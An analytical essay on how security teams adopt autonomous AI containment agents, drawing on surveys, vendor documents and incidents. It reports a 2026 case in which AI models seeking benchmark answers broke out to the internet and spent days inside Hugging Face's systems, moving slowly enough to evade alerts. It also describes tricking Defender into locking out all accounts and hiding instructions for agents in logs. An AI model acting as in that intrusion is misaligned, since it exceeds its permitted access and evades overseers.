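In November 2022, Microsoft added automatic attack disruption to its Defender security software for large companies. The feature combines signals from email, accounts and devices, and its models include decision trees, neural networks and small language models. It resembles a very selective set of IPS rules more than an agent that plans its own investigation. It is still a useful precedent because it cuts off accounts and machines without waiting for human approval, and Microsoft has documented it in detail.

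### Predictions that could fail

If owners treat containment agents as they treated IPSs and WAFs, the predictions in this table should hold:

| Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Reported adoption depends on what a survey counts | Counts of organizations, incidents and actions give similar shares |
| Most owners start in approval mode, and many stay there | Most owners let agents act alone from the start, or end their trials within a few months |
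| Autonomy grows by type of action, with narrow and reversible actions first | Owners hand over all actions at once, or begin with drastic ones |
| Owners exempt critical systems | Agents have the same powers over payroll servers as over laptops |
| Suppliers' defaults affect adoption more than customers' own tuning | Customers use autonomy about equally often whether it is on or off by default |
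| One public wrong containment sets adoption back | Adoption keeps rising after such an incident |

### From 7% to 97%, depending on the question

Four surveys from 2026 cover AI in security operations. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) is based on 444 responses from people who work in monitoring or security operations. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) had 536 respondents, all from organizations that were using AI or planned to. Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI tools for SOCs, and another vendor sponsored his survey. The other two surveys come from vendors. Darktrace published *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), and Gurucul surveyed more than 700 security leaders, as BetaNews describes in *87 percent of organizations are turning to AI-powered SOC tools*.

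The highest figure comes from a single company, the security provider CyberProof. Edy Almer, who leads its agent products, gave the figure in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, an episode of Cyber Sentries, a podcast that CyberProof produces.

| What the figure counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Work that CyberProof has automated | 96–97% | Cyber Sentries |
| Respondents deploying, piloting or evaluating AI tools for the SOC | 87% | BetaNews |
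| Respondents using AI or machine learning in the SOC | 79% | Crowley |
| Respondents whose security software includes agentic AI | 67% | Darktrace |
| Respondents using AI for automated incident response | 39% | Bromiley |
| Respondents with AI in a defined SOC workflow | 36% | Crowley |
| Respondents using AI tools across core detection and response | 31% | BetaNews |
| Respondents whose SOC lets AI take some actions alone | 14% | Darktrace |
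| AI users who call their deployment fully autonomous | 7% | Bromiley |

The first prediction clearly holds. Even within one survey, the share falls from 67% to 14% when the question changes from whether respondents have agentic AI to whether they let AI act alone. Almer did not explain what his 96–97% is a percentage of. He said in the same interview that a person still reviews the response in many cases, so an incident can apparently count as automated even if someone approved the last step.

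The answer also depends on the respondent's job. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of chief information security officers reported that AI could act independently in their SOC, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Among the officers, 5% thought that their AI only made recommendations, while 27% of the analysts did. The two groups may work at different kinds of organization, but Darktrace's explanation is that executives overestimate what their teams have deployed.

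None of these surveys counts containment actions, so an organization whose agent isolates one laptop a year without approval gives the same answer as one whose agent suspends a thousand accounts. The most useful figures would be the share of containment actions that agents take without approval and the share that people later reverse, but no survey reports them.

### Who is still waiting for approval

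Approval mode was the most common arrangement in Darktrace's survey, where 70% of respondents said that AI could act only with human approval and another 13% said that it only made recommendations. Darktrace sells automatic response, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate its customers' caution. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), another vendor survey, reports that 57% required a person to review every AI verdict before closing a case. This requirement is stricter in one way, because it covers even cases that the AI classified as harmless.

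These figures show where owners were in 2026, but only individual accounts show where they started. Nichols (2022), in *Why AAA Washington Chose Autonomous Response*, a customer's story on Darktrace's website, recalls that his organization first set the product to "human confirmation mode" because the organization was averse to risk. The software took about two weeks to learn the network, and the staff soon found its proposals accurate. Nichols implies that they then let it act alone, although he gives no date. They had bought it because nobody was available to respond to an attack at 3 a.m., and human confirmation mode could not solve that problem unless somebody woke up to approve the response. Many IPS owners had no such reason to move beyond a detection-only trial.

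It is harder to tell whether many owners stay in approval mode, because no survey has followed the same owners over several years or asked how long they have been in it. In Darktrace's survey, 74% said they were limiting AI's autonomy until its outputs became easier to explain, but 89% said they already had good visibility into its reasoning. Perhaps good visibility is still not enough, or explainability is only part of what holds them back. Either way, a trial that lasts until explanations improve has no end date, and IPS and WAF trials often stalled because they had none.

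Users of Microsoft's attack disruption are an exception, because it acts without approval unless somebody changes the settings, though some of them may not realize this. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* lists a "Semi" level at which all remediation actions require approval. On another page, Microsoft explains that attack disruption can still start without manual approval at that level. The two pages are consistent if the approval requirement covers only routine cleanup, but an administrator who read only the first could reasonably believe that nothing would be contained without approval.

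### Which actions come first

Microsoft added its containment actions over four years. According to SC Media, it introduced manual containment of unmanaged Windows devices in June 2022. *Automatic disruption of ransomware and BEC attacks with Microsoft 365 Defender*, an early description of the automatic feature reposted by D365Hub, lists two actions: suspending a compromised account and stopping other devices from communicating with a compromised machine. In October 2023, Microsoft added user containment, which blocks a suspicious user's activity on protected devices but leaves the account enabled. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Microsoft was testing automatic isolation, which cuts a device off from almost everything except its security service.

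Staff can undo all of these actions, and the most drastic action against a single machine came last, which fits the prediction. But Microsoft seems to have let the software suspend whole accounts before adding the gentler option of containing a user, so narrow actions did not always come first.

Other suppliers limit autonomy by the system's confidence level as well as by what it does. In July 2026, Blackpoint Cyber released an agent that contains threats to accounts on its own only when they are "high-confidence", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). CyberProof decides case by case whether a response runs automatically, is handled entirely by an agent, or passes from an agent to an expert for the last step.

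Almer also gave an example that counts against the prediction, which suggests that being able to undo an action is not enough if it interrupts important people. He said one of the steps customers find hard to approve is suspending a single user for 15 minutes while an agent finishes its investigation, which is about as narrow and reversible as containment gets. Approval is hard because the decision moves from the head of security to the chief executive and the heads of finance and IT, who want to know whether the provider will get in the way of their employees.

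Petrov (2026) argues for very narrow containment in *Beyond the AI Kill Switch*, a Darktrace post about controlling AI agents themselves. In a laboratory test, a company's AI agent used a tool at an unusual time of day to list cloud servers. Darktrace disabled the permission that gave the agent access to the tool, and the agent kept running. The post presents this as a success, but the agent had made an ordinary inventory request, so the same block at a real company would probably be a mistake. Petrov also warns that other tools may share the same permission and stop working too.

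No survey breaks autonomy down by action. The nearest is Bromiley's question about which decisions respondents would trust AI to make without a person:

- 49% trusted it to classify threats;
- 37% trusted it with incident response;
- 30% trusted it to confirm that a threat was real.

The order is odd, since an agent that cannot tell whether a threat is real should not be responding to it.

### Payroll servers and protected lists

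Suppliers treat critical systems differently. Microsoft said early on that its software would refrain from containing assets critical to the network. Its current documentation allows the software to act on critical machines, using "specific blocking mechanisms" meant to stop an attack from spreading without halting the machines' work. Automatic isolation, the strongest action, is available only for workstations. Owners can also exempt accounts, groups of devices or network addresses, although Microsoft recommends against it.

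These protections have gaps. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes a way to make attack disruption software disable accounts across a laboratory network, including the local domain administrator's. That administrator controls the accounts and machines in a Windows network.

Owners do not always name their critical systems in advance. LevelBlue's *Stories from the SOC* describes a customer that ran automation software on a server with a "Protect" policy, which let the security tool SentinelOne kill programs without human approval. SentinelOne had allowed the software to run for several months, but one evening it rated the software malicious and killed it. The customer complained the next morning that the software was critical and should never be stopped. LevelBlue could not explain the change because SentinelOne's rating method is proprietary. After the incident,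 LevelBlue recommended agreeing with customers on which systems automation should never touch.

*Autonomic Security* (2026), a practitioner's post on a security blog, proposes letting the SOC contain anything that is not on a protected list. The owners of critical applications must add theirs by a deadline. If the finance department forgets to register the account that runs payroll and a containment action stops payroll, finance is responsible. This gives owners a reason to complete the list, but employees who have not been paid may not blame finance.

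The evidence therefore supports the prediction for suppliers, who build in exemptions. There is little evidence about owners, because nobody has published figures on how many use protected lists or what they put on them.

### On unless somebody objects

In 2023, Microsoft announced user containment as an "on-by-default" capability. Customers who want to opt out of attack disruption entirely have to open a support case and explain why. A company spokesperson told CSO Online in 2026 that customers should leave the feature on and make specific exceptions. Microsoft runs new detectors in audit mode first and releases only those that meet its standards, much as some WAF suppliers do with their rules.

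Microsoft says that at least 99% of the detections its software acts on are correct. In Axelsson's hypothetical installation, a detector that caught 70% of intrusions would have to raise false alarms on no more than about 1 in 7 million harmless events to reach 99%. Axelsson's own target was 1 in 100,000. Microsoft's software can reach 99% because it combines many signals and acts only on the clearest cases. However, the figure is Microsoft's own, and it doesn't measure how many attacks the software leaves alone because the evidence is less clear. If the software contains 10,000 incidents at 99% precision, about 100 of those containments are wrong.

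Customers seem to leave many AI tools unchanged. In Crowley's survey, 38% used vendors' AI products without customizing them, 31% customized existing tools and 20% built their own. A year earlier, the SANS Institute's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (2025) found that 42% used vendors' AI products without customizing them. These questions covered AI tools in general, so they support the prediction only indirectly. A proper test would compare products that ship with autonomy on with those that ship with it off, and no such comparison exists.

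Defaults may also help explain why only 14% of Darktrace's respondents reported that AI could act alone. Any respondent with an eligible Defender subscription may have had attack disruption running, and some perhaps did not know it was on or did not think of it as AI. An organization can have automatic containment because nobody decided to change the default, which is also why the tools in the earlier cases stayed in detection-only mode.

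### The lockouts of April 2025

Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes first-hand being unable to sign in to Microsoft Teams on Saturday, April 19, 2025. Microsoft's account service, Entra ID, had marked the writer's password as leaked and blocked him. Other organizations reported several blocked accounts. According to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*, the affected accounts had passwords that were not used anywhere else, so a leak was unlikely.

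Microsoft told customers that it had mistakenly recorded some users' sign-in tokens, temporary proofs that a person has signed in. When it canceled those tokens as a precaution, it accidentally set off false alerts that the users' credentials might have been compromised. Another automatic system acted on those alerts and blocked accounts. Resetting the password unblocked an account.

There is little sign that the Microsoft lockouts set adoption back. Microsoft went on to add more automatic containment, and in the SANS surveys the share of respondents actively using AI for security rose from 50% in 2025 to 78% in 2026. This is only mild evidence against the prediction that a public mistaken containment slows adoption, because the fault lay in a Microsoft procedure rather than an AI agent's judgment, the lockouts were easy to fix, and the surveys asked about AI in general. A fairer test would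 need a widely reported mistake by a containment agent, followed by figures on how many owners went back to approval mode.

### Is the argument already settled?

*Autonomic Security* compares containment agents with IPSs and concludes that people are reopening "a closed argument". According to the post, organizations tolerated false positives from an IPS better than those from an IDS because staff could restore a wrongly blocked connection and move on. The post adds that the IPS became a standard part of firewalls within a decade.

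That last point is true, but a firewall can include an IPS with most of its rules on alert, and the earlier surveys suggest that owners usually blocked only part of what they could. Wrong blocks also did significant harm to some owners. The record better supports the narrower claim that owners will let a machine act where it is usually right and its mistakes do little harm. Containment agents might meet those conditions more often than an IPS could, because they can investigate before they act.

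*Autonomic Security* gives the simple example of an agent that responds to an alarm about password guessing from an outside address. The agent checks the past 24 hours of logs for legitimate traffic from that address. If it finds none, it blocks the address. Otherwise, it passes the case to an analyst. Early detectors that blocked addresses could not make this check, which would have kept many business partners and dial-up customers from being blocked.

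### What a quick investigation is worth

The earlier cost formula compared blocking with letting an event through. An agent adds the option of looking first. Suppose that 10% of a certain kind of alarm are real, a wrong containment costs $500, a successful attack costs $50,000, and every attack succeeds if nobody stops it. Suppose also that:

- an analyst never makes a mistake, but takes so long that 1 in 5 real attacks succeeds first;
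- an agent takes a couple of minutes, during which 1 in 100 real attacks succeeds. It then wrongly contains 1 in 10 of the harmless cases and wrongly dismisses 1 in 100 of the remaining attacks.

| Response to each alarm | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Contain at once | 0.9 × $500 | $450 |
| Analyst investigates first | 0.1 × 0.2 × $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Agent investigates first | $50 for attacks during the wait + $45 for wrong containments + about $50 for dismissed attacks | about $145 |

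Containing immediately works better than waiting for the analyst, even though 9 out of 10 of those containments are wrong. Having the agent investigate first works better than either. When the agent decides to contain, the alarm has about a 52% chance of being real, up from 10% before the investigation, so the action is easier to justify. The agent also weakens the case for containing without investigating, because skipping a two-minute investigation saves much less time than skipping a slow one.

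If the agent wrongly dismissed more than about 7% of attacks, the owner would do better to contain on every alarm. Few owners would notice, since only 25% of respondents in Bromiley's survey tracked the share of real threats that their AI caught. In the same survey, 17% formally tracked its false-positive rate.

The calculation also changes if mistakes are easy to undo. If staff can release a wrongly isolated laptop within minutes, the cost of a wrong containment might fall to $50. Immediate containment would then cost $45 per alarm, compared with about $104 for letting the agent investigate first. For cheap, reversible actions, it can be better to contain first and let the agent investigate afterwards.

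However, reversing the action does not always reverse its effects. *Autonomic Security* points out that re-enabling an account takes seconds but does not undo the damage if a payroll run failed at 2 a.m. because the account was disabled. It also warns that a SOC may respond to threats in minutes while requests to unblock a user wait days in the help desk queue. Its rule is that a team should not automate any containment that it cannot explain or reverse within 60 seconds. Microsoft's isolation expires after a set time, which limits the harm if nobody notices a mistake.

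Microsoft published a case study of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which a malicious file ran on an employee's computer. Defender's automated investigation took 102 seconds from the first alerts to the decision to isolate the machine, and the isolation took another 26 seconds. QNET's staff did not have to do anything, and its parent company praised the result.

The case study covers one successful case chosen by the vendor, and the 128 seconds start from the first alert. It gives the time the file was opened as between 08:30 and 09:22 in one part and as about 09:23 in another. If the earlier range is right, the malicious program may have been running for most of an hour before Defender raised an alert.

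### Do attackers move at machine speed?

Suppliers often argue that attacks have become too fast for people. In a CSO Online article, the consultant Robert Enderle calls human response times "effectively obsolete". SANS Institute estimates that AI attacks gain privileges and move between machines about 47 times as fast as people do. According to Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued guidance in December 2026 that called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents.

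Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, disagreed in September 2026. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, he accepts that attacks are getting faster but sees little evidence that AI is the cause. He cites CrowdStrike's figures on breakout time, the time an attacker takes to get from a first foothold to another machine or to greater privileges. The average for criminal attacks was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. But the average had been falling steadily since before ChatGPT appeared, and worms were spreading automatically decades earlier.

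Hutchins also thinks faster analysis solves the wrong problem. In many organizations, the SOC can raise an incident but has to ask other departments to fix it, and the process can take days. If the fix takes 30 minutes, an attacker who needs 29 will succeed even if an AI analyzes the alarm instantly. He recommends hardening networks so that an attacker who gets in can do less. For alarms that are rarely false, such as those about programs that steal stored passwords, he would isolate the machine and lock the account immediately. Almost every endpoint detection and response product can already do this without generative AI.

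His argument is weaker when he plays down what AI attackers can do. He cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview model took over a simulated company network in only 3 of 10 attempts, although nobody was defending it. But in July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that an AI system had broken into its production systems with no person directing it. OpenAI later said the system consisted of its own models, which had been looking for the answers to a benchmark. According to Cohesity's *When AI agents go rogue*, the models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and then spent four and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

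The incident happened on a real network, so it weakens the argument from the laboratory test, but it does not show that such attacks are common. Almer said that CyberProof had not yet seen agents run an attack on its customers from start to finish. In Bromiley's survey, 45% of respondents reported a confirmed AI-enabled attack in the past year and another 33% a suspected one, but these included phishing messages and faked videos, which have little to do with how fast an intruder moves through a network.

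The Hugging Face intrusion was not especially quick either. The models took about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, an average of fewer than three a minute. SANS Institute describes an AI-run attack, possibly the same one, with about 20,000 commands and four days between the first reconnaissance and the full attack. SANS says the defenders missed it because the agent worked slowly along many paths and never triggered an alert serious enough to wake anyone. Isolating a machine in 128 seconds does not help if nothing prompts the isolation. An agent that investigates minor alerts and connects them might have helped much more.

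The two sides are closer on containment than on AI. Hutchins wants machines to act at once on clear alarms, and his figures are a strong argument against routine approval mode. In the earlier queueing example, an alarm waited an average of 2.8 hours for an analyst, nearly six times the average breakout time. His point about slow departments also applies to agents in approval mode, because they wait for the same people. Almer acknowledged that CyberProof's agents are sometimes slower than its simple automatic responses because a person reviews their work. The two sides still disagree about how many alarms are too ambiguous for a fixed rule but clear enough for an agent to act on after a few minutes' investigation, and nobody has published a count.

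### Problems that agents inherit

An agent usually starts from the same alarms as an analyst. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed and interviewed SOC staff, who attributed many false alarms to legitimate behavior that happened to match a rule. Agents should be better than an IPS at recognizing such cases, but the information they need is often not in any log. Almer's analysts regularly phone his developers to ask whether they meant to run a piece of malware, and the developers often say yes.

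Agents also make errors. In Bromiley's survey, 63% of respondents reported significant shortcomings in how AI detected or responded to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. False positives were among the main complaints. About two-thirds said AI had misled their team at least once in the past year. In Prophet Security's survey, only 30% of AI users said the AI's verdicts matched an experienced analyst's at least 90% of the time.

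Responsibility is also still divided. Only 24% of respondents to Crowley's survey said their SOC was fully integrated with the team that runs the network. *Autonomic Security* describes the same unequal blame that discouraged network managers from blocking. An analyst who causes a brief outage faces a postmortem and an angry vice president, but one who fails to contain an attack gets a report explaining that the decision was reasonable at the time.

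Automatic action can also confuse the people it is meant to help. CSO Online recounts a case from Enriquez's paper in which an employee entered a password on a fake website in spring 2025. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account and restricted sign-ins on several devices. The security analysts did not know Defender had done this, so they mistook the restrictions for signs of an attack spreading through the network and called in senior managers before anyone worked out the cause.

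The oldest of these problems is false evidence. In the 1990s, an attacker could forge the addresses of an organization's suppliers so that its detector blocked them. Enriquez did the modern equivalent in a laboratory test. He imitated an intruder using several identities, and Defender rated an attack as likely enough to disable all 18 user accounts on the network, which left nobody able to use its central account system.

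Microsoft declined to comment on the paper. The test was small, and an attacker would presumably need to be inside the network already, whereas anyone on the internet could forge a ping. But the damage is greater than from a forged ping, because the people locked out include those who would repair it. Johannes Ullrich, SANS's dean of research, warned that attackers could use such features to disrupt administrators' accounts and delay a response, and said owners must tune the features carefully.

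An agent that investigates before acting is harder to fool with a single forged event. But it also reads more material that outsiders can write, such as emails and log entries, where an attacker may hide instructions to the agent. One safeguard is to limit how many accounts an agent can disable in an hour without approval. That would have kept some of Enriquez's 18 users working, but would also slow the response to a real attacker who had stolen all 18 passwords.
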